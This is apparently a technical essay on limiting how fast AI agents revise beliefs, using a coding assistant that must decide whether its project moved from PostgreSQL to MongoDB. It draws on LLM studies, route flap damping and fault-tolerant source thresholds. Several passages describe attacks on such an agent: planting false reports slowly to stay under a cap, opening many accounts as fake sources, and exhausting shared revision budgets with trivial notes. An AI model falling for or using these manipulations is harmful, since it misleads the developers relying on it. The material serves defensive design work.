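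Measurement error matters for language models too, because an operator has to estimate the model's credence, and random error in the estimate looks like movement. The alarms also miss several kinds of failure. An agent that ignores some messages but handles the rest correctly passes the movement test, although it may be stubborn. An agent can also pass if a series of planted reports leads it smoothly to the wrong answer, unless someone adds the true answer to the end of the record.

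Both alarms also fail when the fact changes, because the derivations assume that the claim stays true or false throughout. Suppose that 10% of teams change databases each month, and that the assistant is certain today that its project uses PostgreSQL. It should expect its credence in that claim to average 0.9 next month, so its credence is no longer a martingale. If a project switches every quarter and its configuration files show each switch, the assistant's credence might go from 0.99 to 0.01 and back. Each switch adds 0.96 to its movement, so both alarms will eventually go off even though the assistant has made no mistake.

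Adding a date to the claim, as Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed, makes the mathematical bounds on belief movement apply again. "The project used PostgreSQL on 1 October" is either true or false, and later events can't change that. But each new date creates a new claim with its own limit on movement, so the bounds no longer limit how far today's belief may differ from yesterday's. An operator therefore needs some way of detecting change in the project to tell whether the agent is revising its beliefs erratically or the project itself keeps changing.

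### Protection as insurance against wrong likelihoods

These bounds hold automatically for an agent that uses Bayes' rule with correct likelihoods and a sound starting credence. *Divisible Updating*, an economics paper on other ways of revising beliefs, notes that Bayesian beliefs converge on the truth when the agent's model of its evidence is correctly specified. Correct likelihoods allow for the chance that a message is mistaken, copied or planted. An agent that has them needs no added protection, because it already revises its beliefs slowly when the evidence is weak and quickly when it is strong.

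Limits are useful because real agents use wrong likelihoods. Suppose the assistant receives three reports of a move to MongoDB, treats them as independent, and gives each a likelihood ratio of four. Its credence in PostgreSQL falls from 0.95 to 0.23. The table shows what it should have believed in four situations.

| Actual situation | Warranted credence in PostgreSQL |
|---|---|
| The assistant is right about the reports | 0.23 |
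| It overrates the sources, and the true ratio for each report is 1.5 | 0.85 |
| It counts one report three times, because two repeat the first | 0.83 |
| An attacker has made such reports equally common whether or not the project has moved | 0.95 |

Now suppose a limit stops the assistant's credence from falling by more than 0.10 a day, and all three reports arrive on the same day. The assistant ends the day at 0.85. If it misjudged the reports in any of the ways listed, this is close to the right credence. But if it judged them correctly, the warranted credence is 0.23, and the limit increases its expected error. If we measure error as the squared difference between the credence and the truth (one if the claim is true, zero if it is false), the expected error is 0.18 at a credence of 0.23 and 0.56 at 0.85.

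The limit makes the agent's beliefs less accurate when nothing has gone wrong. In this example, if the only risk is that two reports repeat the first, the limit reduces the expected error only when the probability of repetition is above about 52%. Real limits may do less harm, for instance if the assistant can check a configuration file and lift the restriction within minutes. But a limit that does little harm when the reports are true is usually also easier for an attacker to overcome.

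One objection to a limit is that an agent with wrong likelihoods should correct them instead. If the assistant knows that reports are often copies, it should give repeated reports less weight, and if it overrates a source, it should trust that source less. Either correction would improve all its later beliefs, whereas a limit slows its response to true and false reports alike. The objection is right wherever a designer can measure the error. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma how accurate its adviser was, so they could show that the model gave opposing advice too much weight. A developer could use similar tests to train the fault out.

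Often, though, nobody has the figures needed for a correction. An attacker will try to make planted reports look like those from the sources the assistant trusts most, and can change tactics once the designer adjusts the weights. Language models also don't usually keep their likelihoods in a table that someone could edit. The direction of the error can vary too. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If an agent shared this pattern, reducing the weight of all evidence by the same factor would improve its response to weak reports but worsen its response to strong ones.

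A limit works even when nobody knows which likelihood is wrong, so it makes sense to correct the errors that can be measured and use limits against the rest. The alarms can help with the correction because different errors affect movement differently. In simulations with 20 signals, Augenblick and Rabin modelled two faults by raising either the odds from earlier evidence or the likelihood ratio of new evidence to a power, where a power of one is correct. When they lowered the power on earlier evidence to 0.75, so that the agent partly forgot what it had learned, movement was 2.44 times the fall in uncertainty. Raising the power on new evidence to 1.25 gave a ratio of only 1.27. Partial forgetting can therefore cause far more excess movement than a moderate overreaction to new messages, and a designer who sees a very large excess might do well to check the agent's memory before its trust in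 sources.

### How language models compare with the standard

Researchers have used the martingale property to test whether language models revise beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context window without changing its weights. They gave models a series of observations, had them generate more, and checked whether the models' predictions drifted as their own output accumulated. A Bayesian's predictions would not drift on average, because its own guesses add no new information about the world. The experiments in ordinary language, which included predictions about a novel disease, used 100 observations and 50 generated continuations per run.

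According to *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), this work falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The paper also cites a more favourable result from Gupta and others, who found that models could follow Bayes' rule after seeing many coin flips, even from a biased starting point. Negative results were more common in realistic settings with complex language.

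He and colleagues then applied the property to reasoning. They had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason about forecasting questions, about opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and about whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. They then fitted a line across many questions:

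change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. It should be close to zero, because a Bayesian's present belief doesn't predict the direction of its next change. A score of 0.10 means that, in one step of reasoning, a belief at 0.9 gains 0.08 relative to a belief at 0.1.

When the models reasoned step by step on their own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. The reasoning tended to strengthen the models' existing beliefs, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the average score, from 0.075 to 0.072. Scores further from zero were associated with less accurate forecasts, but the study did not establish the same link for paper reviews.

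Entrenchment is nearly the opposite of thrashing, but it does not necessarily contradict the evidence that models give in too easily. He and colleagues studied how beliefs changed through a model's own reasoning, not in response to outside evidence. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, though none differed significantly from zero. A model could therefore overreact to a message and then, through its own reasoning, become more confident in the resulting belief. Limiting its response to messages would address only the overreaction.

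Long tasks bring a further problem. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on games that required inferring a hidden fact. In one set, the opponent chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. Because the hidden fact stayed the same, evidence about it should have accumulated as Bayes' rule prescribes. The researchers trained simple statistical probes to read the models' estimates from their internal activity, and also asked the models directly.

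The models' updates drifted away from Bayesian coherence as play continued. They gave too much weight to the first and most recent observations, and Sobotka and colleagues warn of underreaction over time. A short test can therefore miss failures that appear late in a task. The probes were also more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five comparisons, so an alarm that relies on an agent's stated confidence may be less reliable than one that uses probes.

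The tests so far need a history of changes, whereas an operator would like to know in advance which beliefs are likely to give way. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, propose a measure based on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief. On this theory, a claim counts as a stable belief only if it stays sufficiently probable when the agent supposes any other claim that it doesn't reject. Dies and colleagues turn this all-or-nothing condition into a score:

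stability of a belief = share of the other claims the model doesn't reject under which the belief stays above the threshold

Suppose the coding assistant has ten other claims about the project that it doesn't reject. PostgreSQL remains probable enough when the assistant supposes each of eight of them in turn, but not when it supposes that the team has hired a MongoDB specialist or cancelled its PostgreSQL hosting. The stability is then 0.8. Another belief with the same credence might have a stability of 0.3.

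Dies and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the internal activity of 12 models as they processed sentences of the form "Given x, P". Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The researchers then repeatedly challenged the models' beliefs in conversation. Among beliefs that started with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

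A designer could use such a score to decide which beliefs need the most protection, but the score doesn't measure whether those beliefs are true. If an attacker plants several false notes that support one another, the resulting belief about MongoDB could be very stable, and the assistant would then resist the developers' attempts to correct it.

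## How can an agent limit how fast and how often it revises?

A designer can limit how many times an agent changes its beliefs, how large each change is, how much the beliefs change in total over a period, or when the agent starts acting on a new belief. The designer can also give the agent a strong starting belief that each new message moves only slightly. Researchers have tested strong starting beliefs and slow learning with language models. A cap on the number of changes has been published as a proposal but not implemented, and the other limits are borrowed from engineering fields such as internet routing.

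### Capping the number of revisions

*Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) proposes a cap on revisions for a language model that checks whether a program is secure. The model breaks the question into claims, such as "this library handles hostile input safely", and attaches each claim to a part of the program. It grades the evidence for and against each claim separately, as absent, weak or strong. In the basic version, these grades can only rise. Each claim has two grades that can each rise at most twice, so an analysis of ten claims must settle after at most 40 rises.

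This rule leaves no way to correct a mistake. If the model graded a claim using a security notice about the wrong version of a library, it could never lower the grade. Mitchell and Wang therefore suggest "bounded replacement", which allows each part of the program a fixed number of new claims, retracted claims and lowered grades. Between these events, grades rise as before.

Suppose one part of the program holds a single claim and may lower that claim's grade three times. The grade can rise up to four times at the start and up to four times after each reduction, so it can change at most 19 times (16 rises and three reductions), whatever the model reads. With H possible rises at the start and after each reduction, and D permitted reductions, the maximum number of changes is (D + 1) × H + D.

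The proof guarantees that the changes end, but not that they end on the right answer. Once the model has used its three reductions, a mistaken grade stays, although the model can still record opposing evidence. Mitchell and Wang acknowledge that their framework cannot make up for an agent that consistently misjudges evidence. They also describe an alternative in which the model saves its corrections until the analysis settles, resets the affected grades and starts another round, with a limit on the number of rounds. They have not yet built or evaluated either version.

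A fixed number of revisions suits a task that ends. A coding assistant that serves the same project for years would eventually use up its revisions, so it needs a daily or weekly limit.

### Capping the size of each step

The simplest cap cuts down any evidence stronger than some amount c:

new log-odds = old log-odds + evidence, cut to lie between −c and +c

Log-odds are a better unit than credence for capping revisions. A cap of 0.10 on changes in credence lets an agent fall from 0.95 to 0.85, which takes evidence worth 1.21 units of log-odds, or from 0.55 to 0.45, which takes only 0.40 units. The cap is therefore three times as strict for an undecided agent as for a confident one. A cap of one unit of log-odds is equally strict at every credence, because the agent never treats a message as more than about 2.7 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, or the reverse.

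Capping the effect of each message does little if the sender can send more messages. Three messages that each lower the assistant's value by one unit would take it from 2.94 to just below zero within a minute. The updater below instead caps the net change in a day.

```
belief = 2.94     # log-odds for PostgreSQL that the assistant acts on
target = 2.94     # the same log-odds with no limit applied
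start  = 2.94     # belief at the start of the day
cap    = 1.0      # largest net change in one day
queue  = true     # if false, discard the excess each night

on each new day:
    if not queue: target = belief
    start = belief
    move()

on each message:
    target = target + weight(message)
    move()

move():
    belief = target, limited to between start - cap and start + cap
```

Suppose the team really has moved to MongoDB, and six units of evidence arrive on the first morning, perhaps a changed configuration file and confirmation from two developers. This evidence would be about 400 times as likely if the team had moved as if it had not. Without a cap, the assistant's credence in PostgreSQL would fall from 0.95 to 0.045 at once. With a cap of one unit a day, the result depends on what happens to the other five units.

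| End of day | Credence if the excess is queued | Credence if the excess is discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.486 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.258 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.113 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.875 |

If the updater queues the excess, the belief falls below 0.5 on day three. By then the assistant has written code for the wrong database for two days. If the updater discards the excess, the belief stays at about 0.87 until someone supplies more evidence, even though the assistant has already seen overwhelming proof against it.

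Queueing delays an attack that relies on planted evidence, but the attack still succeeds on day three unless someone discovers the false messages first. If a developer exposes them on day two, the updater can subtract their weight from the target, and the belief returns to 0.95 the same day. To do this, the updater must have stored each message's weight and source.

A cap also can't correct an agent that overreacts to weak evidence, because it only cuts down large changes.

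### An allowance that refills

A daily cap treats a belief that has been stable for a year in the same way as one that reversed yesterday. A refilling allowance lets the stable one change faster. The agent saves up unused allowance to a maximum of B, regains r units a day, and spends allowance equal to the size of each change:

allowance = the smaller of B and (allowance left + r × days since the last change)

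The belief can move by at most B + r × T over any T days. With B at three units and r at one unit a day, the same six units of evidence would lower the assistant's belief from 0.95 to 0.486 on the first day. The assistant would switch to MongoDB immediately and apply the remaining three units over the next three days. If contrary evidence arrived on the second day, the belief could move back by only one unit a day, because the first change had used up the allowance.

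The designer has to decide which changes count toward the allowance. If every movement counts, ten weak messages that alternately add and subtract 0.3 units use up the whole allowance and leave the belief where it began. An attacker could send such messages to stop the agent from revising a belief. Counting only the net change since the start of the day, as the updater above does, avoids the problem.

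### Strong starting beliefs and slow uptake

An agent can also revise slowly because each message carries little weight. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, built this into simulated debaters whose beliefs sit outside the language model. Software splits each message into separate arguments and scores the strength s of each one from 0 to 1. A fixed rule then adds them up:

log-odds = sum of ± ln(1 + s × weight)

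Each argument's sign depends on which side it supports. Its weight is a setting called anchoring (a) if the agent started with the argument, or uptake (u) if the argument came up in the debate. The engine converts the result to a stance between −1 (against) and +1 (in favour), where the stance equals twice the credence minus one. It then prompts the model to write its next reply from that position.

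Because s cannot exceed 1, no argument can move the log-odds by more than ln(1 + u). With an uptake u of 0.2, the limit is about 0.18, so an agent at 95% would need at least 17 new arguments to fall below even odds, compared with at least five at an uptake of 1.0.

Yang and colleagues tested five values of each setting in 15-round debates on compulsory voting. The agent began in favour, and a scripted opponent argued against it. The table shows the average final stance with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, at each setting's lowest and highest values.

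| Setting varied | Final stance at 0.2 | Final stance at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake, with anchoring at 0.7 | +0.81 | −0.49 |
| Anchoring, with uptake at 0.4 | −0.37 | +0.80 |

Both settings worked in the intended direction with all three models tested. But at an uptake of 1.0, the final stance was −0.49 with GPT-4o-mini, −0.96 with Qwen 3.5 9B and −0.99 with Gemma 4 E4B, so a designer could not expect the same setting to give the same result with a different model. The test also provides little evidence about how language models revise beliefs by themselves, because the researchers chose the rule that computes the stance, and they acknowledge that changes in stance largely reflect that rule by design.

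A low uptake limits how far each argument moves an agent but not the total, so the agent can still revise quickly. In a separate test with uptake fixed at 0.2, Yang and colleagues compared agents that split each message into an average of 6.34 arguments with agents that stored it as a single record. Splitting reduced the final gap between two opposed debaters by 1.086 on a scale from 0 to 2. This is probably because a message with six points counted six times, though the test did not separate this from other effects of splitting. If repeated counting is the reason, someone could move such an agent further by making many small points.

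The engine does guard against plain repetition. When two arguments on the same side are similar enough, only the stronger one counts, and repeating an equivalent claim three or five times left the stance unchanged. An earlier version, which Yang and colleagues used for the tests of uptake and anchoring, marked the weaker argument as inactive but never subtracted its effect. The current version can recompute the sum from the active arguments, so removing an argument also removes its influence.

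To compare the rule with human behaviour, the researchers replayed 2,495 people's online discussions through it. Low uptake with moderate anchoring fitted the whole group best, but high uptake fitted the people whose views moved in the direction of the evidence, and near-zero uptake fitted the 1,379 whose views did not move. These groups are known only after the discussion ends, so a designer cannot use them to choose a setting in advance.

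Two settings can also lead to the same final belief by different routes. Yang and colleagues looked for such pairs in 2,441 of the discussions and found them in 958. In 869 of those, the two stances were at least 0.20 apart at some point. This matters for an agent that acts throughout a task, because a test that compared only final beliefs would miss what the agent did before reaching them.

Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, use counts of evidence instead of log-odds. An agent holds a count α for a claim and β against it, and its credence is α / (α + β). It starts with counts α₀ and β₀, whose sum κ is the prior strength. A second language model reads each message and rates how far it supports the claim, from 0 to 1. Calling this rating e, the update is

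α = α₀ + γ × (α − α₀) + e

β = β₀ + γ × (β − β₀) + (1 − e)

where γ, the forgetting factor, sets how much earlier evidence survives each new message. With γ at 1 the agent keeps everything it has heard. With γ at 0.7, the value in most of the experiments, it loses 30% of the accumulated evidence each time but never forgets its starting counts.

The table shows how the two settings affect the coding assistant under this rule if it starts at 0.95 for PostgreSQL and every message fully supports MongoDB.

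| Prior strength κ | Credence after one message | Lowest credence it can ever reach, with γ = 0.7 | Messages needed to fall below 0.5, with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 15 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 29 |

With a prior strength of 4 and a forgetting factor of 0.7, the assistant would never switch to MongoDB, even after a thousand true reports. It can hold at most 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, messages' worth of new evidence, and its starting belief always outweighs them. Forgetting therefore makes the original belief permanent instead of making the agent more open to change. Akbar and colleagues wanted this effect because they were simulating lasting disagreement between people, but it would be a serious fault in an agent that has to follow a changing project.

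They tested the rule on groups of 20 agents discussing transport policy in a fictional town, using four language models, and tried seven prior strengths from 0.5 to 32. They then estimated each prior strength from how far the agents' beliefs moved. The estimates were always in the correct order but somewhat low. Agents set to 32, for example, behaved as if set to between 25 and 30. For the forgetting factor, Akbar and colleagues tried seven values in a simulation without language models, then compared 0.7 with 1 using GPT-5.4-mini. Disagreement persisted at 0.7 and nearly vanished at 1.

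A stronger prior also protected agents against small repeated errors. The second model sometimes misread messages slightly in one direction. In groups with almost no prior strength, these errors accumulated. Opinions in these groups averaged 0.50 at the start, but everyone ended up agreeing on 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5.4 misread messages in both directions about equally, and its group stayed at 0.50. With all four models, beliefs in groups that included agents with strong priors ended close to the values theory predicted.

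Even a few liars can influence agents that have a strong prior. When Akbar and colleagues fixed the opinions of 5% to 40% of the agents, the average opinion of the others rose smoothly with the size of the fixed group. They prove that their rule cannot produce a tipping point, so even one planted agent always has some influence. A designer who wants agents to ignore a few unsupported messages needs a threshold.

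Both projects show that a designer can control how quickly an agent revises its beliefs. Neither measured whether its settings made agents more accurate or harder to attack, so they don't establish how quickly an agent should revise them.

### Hysteresis

Hysteresis limits when an agent acts on a change in its credence, without altering the credence itself. With two options, the rule needs a single margin h. For example, an assistant choosing between PostgreSQL and MongoDB switches to MongoDB when the log-odds for PostgreSQL fall below −h, and switches back when they rise above +h. In between, it keeps whichever database it is using.

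Suppose two reports have brought the assistant's log-odds for PostgreSQL down to 0.17, and further reports alternately subtract and add 1.39. The log-odds then move between −1.21 and 0.17, and an assistant that always picks the more probable database switches with every report. With h at 1.39, equivalent to credences of 0.2 and 0.8, it never switches. If the fact doesn't change and the credences are sound, swings between 0.2 and 0.8 should be rare.

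The price is that the assistant sometimes acts on the less probable option. At a credence of 0.3 in PostgreSQL it keeps writing PostgreSQL code, although MongoDB is more than twice as likely. This can still be sensible if switching takes a lot of work. Let L be the loss from using the wrong database until the next review, C the cost of switching, and p the credence in the current database. Switching is worthwhile when

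(1 − 2p) × L > C

If rewriting the code is 60% as bad as using the wrong database, the assistant should switch only when p falls below 0.2. If switching has no downside, the threshold is 0.5 and hysteresis has no benefit. An agent should therefore require a wide margin before reversing a decision that affects forty files and a narrow one before reversing a decision about the next query.

### What happened when internet routers used such a limit

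Internet routing combined hysteresis with a limit based on recent instability. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can reach. When a faulty link makes a route repeatedly disappear and return, which engineers call flapping, every change makes other routers recalculate their routes. In the 1990s, the resulting updates could overload routers, and when one failed, the load on the others increased.

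Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan (1998), in *BGP Route Flap Damping*, set out a remedy. A router keeps a penalty for each route, adds 1 whenever a neighbour withdraws it, and lets the penalty decay over time:

penalty after time t = penalty × 2^(−t / half-life)

When the penalty exceeds a cutoff, the router stops using the route. It starts again once the penalty falls below a lower reuse threshold, or after a maximum time. If a route disappears four times per half-life, the penalty after successive withdrawals is 1, 1.84, 2.55 and 3.14, and levels off near 6.3. With a cutoff of 1.5 and a reuse threshold of 0.75, the router suppresses a route after two or three withdrawals and restores it after about two half-lives of stability.

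Villamizar and colleagues preferred damping to a fixed waiting time because a fixed wait delays every route, while damping lets a route with a stable history change at once. They also recommended suppressing only the use of an unstable route, never its removal, so that reports of broken connections still get through. An agent could similarly accept immediately that someone may no longer approve payments, but wait before accepting that someone new may.

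In practice damping also suppressed valid routes, and many operators turned it off. In 2002, Mao, Govindan and colleagues showed in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* that damping could greatly lengthen the time the network took to settle on relatively stable routes. When a route failed, routers tried other paths to the same destination and announced each one, so a single fault could produce a burst of updates that other routers counted as repeated flapping. The problem was worst for well-connected sites because they had more alternative paths. Pei, Massey and Zhang later found that damping worked as intended only when a route flapped persistently, and that a small number of flaps led to longer delays than expected.

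*Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) traced much of the harm to thresholds that were too low. Cisco's routers added 1,000 points to a route's penalty for a withdrawal and 500 for a change in its details, suppressed the route at 2,000, and restored it at 750. Two withdrawals and one change in quick succession were therefore enough to suppress a route. With the default half-life of 15 minutes, a penalty of 2,000 takes about 21 minutes to decay to 750. The table shows how different thresholds would have affected real traffic in one week of 2010.

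| Suppression threshold | Address blocks suppressed | Update traffic, as a share of traffic without damping |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.16% | 53.11% |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 81.03% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 88.74% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 avoided suppressing 90% of the blocks that had been suppressed, and still removed 19% of the traffic. This was possible because 3% of blocks caused 36% of messages in the same study. Pelsser and colleagues recommended a threshold of at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 for cautious operators. They also suggested a test mode in which the router calculates penalties without suppressing anything, so that operators can see what a setting would do before relying on it.

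A revision budget should count underlying events rather than messages. A single database migration might produce a changed configuration file, several failed tests, a temporary return to PostgreSQL and a dozen automatic notices, all within an hour. A budget that counts messages would treat this as thrashing and freeze the belief just when it needs to change. Counting events requires a record of what caused each message. A designer could also run the budget in test mode for a few weeks and check which true changes it would have blocked.

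### Order, patience and exhausted budgets

Under some limits, the same evidence produces different beliefs depending on when it arrives. If the updater discards evidence above the limit, six units arriving in one morning leave the assistant at 0.87, while the same six units spread over six days take it to 0.045. An attacker can exploit this by sending false reports slowly, whereas honest developers tend to report a migration all at once.

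Queueing solves this problem as long as the queue holds a running total, as the target does in the updater above. Once the belief has caught up, it depends only on the sum of the evidence. If the agent instead handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, an attacker can delay an important correction by filling the queue with trivial messages. Queueing does not help when the forgetting factor is below 1, because the update rule itself gives later messages more weight. It also does not remove order effects inside the language model. Mitchell and Wang warn that a model may judge a claim differently depending on what it has already examined.

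An attacker can get around a cap on revision speed by spreading false reports over time. Planting one report a day, each worth one unit, takes the assistant below even odds on day three without ever exceeding the cap. Lowering the cap to 0.1 units would extend this to 30 days, but the assistant would then also take 30 days to accept a true migration, however good the evidence. Route flap damping has the same weakness. With a half-life of ten minutes and a cutoff of 2, a route that disappears every ten minutes can keep flapping indefinitely, because half the penalty decays before the next withdrawal. Villamizar and colleagues suggested using separate settings for severe short-term flapping and mild long-term flapping, with very slow decay for the latter.

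The equivalent of slow decay for beliefs is a cumulative record of how far each source has moved a belief over months. If no source may contribute more than two units in total, a single patient attacker can lower the assistant's credence in PostgreSQL only from 0.95 to 0.72. An attacker with two apparently separate sources could lower it to 0.26, so the protection depends on recognising when sources are really the same. The limit also restricts an honest developer who is the only person who knows about the migration.

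Finally, trivial changes can use up a daily limit on revisions that all beliefs share. Suppose the assistant may revise ten beliefs a day. If an attacker uses up all ten in the morning with contradictory notes about code formatting, the assistant cannot record that afternoon that a manager has lost the authority to approve payments. In a related attack on routers, someone generates false flapping to make them suppress a victim's routes. Pelsser and colleagues expected their higher thresholds to reduce this risk only slightly.

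If each topic has its own revision budget, notes about formatting can't block corrections about payments. A separate budget for each source likewise keeps attackers from using up everyone else's revisions. Both approaches raise the total number of revisions the agent allows, though. Fifty topics with ten revisions a day each allow 500 a day, and anyone who can create new accounts can get new source budgets.

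A designer can have the agent ask a person to decide the remaining cases. In the updater above, the gap between the target and the belief measures how much evidence has not yet been applied, so the assistant could ask a developer whenever the gap exceeds, say, three units. Six units of evidence for MongoDB would leave a gap of five on the first morning. The developer could check the configuration file and lift the cap within minutes, which would avoid two days of work on the wrong database. An attacker can also trigger so many requests that the developer starts approving them without looking, so each source needs a limit on how many requests it can cause.

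## How much evidence should it take to overturn a belief?

Limiting how fast an agent revises its beliefs slows its response to true and false reports alike, and a patient attacker can still get past the limit. Under a corroboration rule, an agent keeps its belief until enough separate sources contradict it, then changes it at once. This abandons the AGM principle that new information always takes priority. *Belief revision* (Dragoni, 1997) also abandons that principle. Its model combines logical reasoning with numerical measures of uncertainty and is meant for systems whose sources differ in reliability. Dragoni thought that only numerical methods offer a practical way to decide which beliefs to give up.

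The calculations below assume that the sources make their mistakes independently of one another.

### How many reports Bayes' rule requires

The coding assistant starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the project uses PostgreSQL. The likelihood ratio of four used so far could describe a report from a source that is right 80% of the time, whichever database the project uses (0.8 / 0.2). Two such reports raise the assistant's credence in MongoDB to 0.46, and a third raises it to 0.77.

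A "three sources" rule therefore follows from Bayes' rule in this case, because 19 lies between 4² and 4³. In general, the number of agreeing reports needed to make the new claim more likely than the old one is the smallest whole number n for which

n > ln(odds of the present belief) / ln(likelihood ratio of one report)

| Credence in the present belief | Sources right 60% of the time | Sources right 80% of the time | Sources right 98% of the time |
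|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 18 | 5 | 2 |

The quality of the sources matters more here than the strength of the belief. With sources that are right 80% of the time, overturning a belief held at 99.9% confidence takes three more reports than overturning one held at 90%. Using sources that are right 60% of the time instead roughly triples the number of reports needed. If the assistant also uses hysteresis and switches only when its credence in MongoDB reaches 0.8, it needs a fourth report, because three leave its credence at 0.77.

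Reports that support the present belief count too. When all sources are equally reliable, each report for PostgreSQL cancels one for MongoDB, so only the difference between the two totals matters. Three reports for MongoDB and none for PostgreSQL give a credence in MongoDB of 0.77. Adding two reports for PostgreSQL lowers it to 0.17, even though most of the sources still favour MongoDB.

### Fixed rules

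Many designers will prefer a fixed rule, such as "switch if at least k of n sources agree", because it needs no probabilities and anyone can check whether the agent followed it. Suppose the assistant asks five developers, each of whom is right 80% of the time. The table shows how often each rule leads it to accept a false claim that the project has moved, and how often it misses a real move.

| Reports for MongoDB required | False claim accepted | Real move missed | Overall error if 5% of such claims are true |
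|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 26.3% | 0.7% | 25.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67.2% | 3.4% |

A simple majority, three of five reports, gives an error rate of 5.8%, which is worse than the 5% the assistant would get by never switching at all. Requiring four of five works best. Bayes' rule gives the same threshold, since four reports against one leave a difference of three. But the best rule depends on how harmful each mistake is. If missing a real move does ten times as much damage as accepting a false one, three of five is better.

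A rule that sets the number of reports required (k) but not the number of sources asked (n) is much weaker than it looks. Suppose an assistant concludes that a team has moved off PostgreSQL once three developers say so, however many it has heard from. If each of 15 developers has a 20% chance of mistakenly reporting a move, the chance of at least three mistaken reports is 60%. The assistant would need to record reports that the team still uses PostgreSQL as well, or limit how many sources it asks.

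A fixed rule also leaves the belief unchanged until the last required report arrives. With Bayes' rule, the assistant's credence in PostgreSQL falls to 0.54 after two reports. At that level, the assistant has good reason to look for a third source before starting a large job, but not to rewrite the code.

### When some of the sources are false

An average accuracy of 80% is a poor guide to an attacker's reports, because their errors are not random. Designers of fault-tolerant computer systems instead assume an upper limit, f, on the number of components that may behave arbitrarily. If at most f sources are false, any f + 1 sources that give matching reports must include at least one honest source.

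The honest sources must also be able to supply f + 1 matching reports on their own, since the false ones may stay silent or contradict them. At least n − f of the n sources are honest, so n − f must be at least f + 1, which means n must be at least 2f + 1. Tolerating one false source takes two matching reports from three sources, and tolerating two takes three from five.

This guarantee assumes that honest sources are never wrong. Suppose attackers control two of the five developers' accounts and use both to report a move that hasn't happened. Under a three-of-five rule, they need only one of the three honest developers to make the same mistake. If each honest developer is wrong 20% of the time, the assistant has a 49% chance of accepting the false report, compared with 5.8% when all five are honest. To allow for up to e honest mistakes as well as f false sources, the assistant needs f +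 e + 1 matching reports from at least 2(f + e) + 1 sources. For two false sources and one honest mistake, it needs four matching reports from a pool of at least seven.

The guarantee also assumes that the assistant can tell sources apart. An attacker who opens ten accounts counts as ten sources, so f must be at least the number of false accounts, not just the number of attackers. If anyone can open an account, no value of f is safe. The assistant can't learn f from the reports, because liars who agree look just like honest sources who agree. The designer has to justify f in some other way, for example by limiting who can open an account or write to the project's repository.

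### How much authority an outside signal should have

So far the assistant has treated its own belief as a fixed starting point. Zhao, Liu and colleagues, in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, studied how far a model should let a tool's result change an answer it has already reached. They describe the belief after using the tool as a weighted average on the log-odds scale:

revised log-odds = (1 − λ) × own log-odds + λ × log-odds after relying on the tool

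Zhao and colleagues prove a threshold for when a model should give any authority to an outside signal from a tool. The signal's authority, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and the proof uses a standard measure of loss that penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. If the model's own log-odds for the correct answer are at least as high as those the tool supports on average, any positive λ increases the expected loss, so λ should be zero. For example, if a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 and the tool alone would support 0.80, setting λ to 0.5 lowers the model's probability to 0.90. If the model's log-odds are lower than those the tool supports on average, some positive λ reduces the expected loss.

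Evidence from independent reports should add up, so averaging is the wrong way to combine them. If the assistant is 95% confident in PostgreSQL and an independent source that is right 80% of the time agrees, the assistant's confidence should rise to 98.7%, but averaging lowers it to 90%. The averaging formula better describes a case where a tool result leads the model to work out the same question again.

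The assistant has to apply the threshold to agreeing reports taken together. If it applied the threshold to each report separately, it would ignore every source that is right 80% of the time, no matter how many agreed. Starting from even odds, two agreeing reports are right with odds of 16 to 1, which is below the assistant's own odds of 19 to 1. Three are right with odds of 64 to 1, so the threshold, applied this way, also requires three reports.

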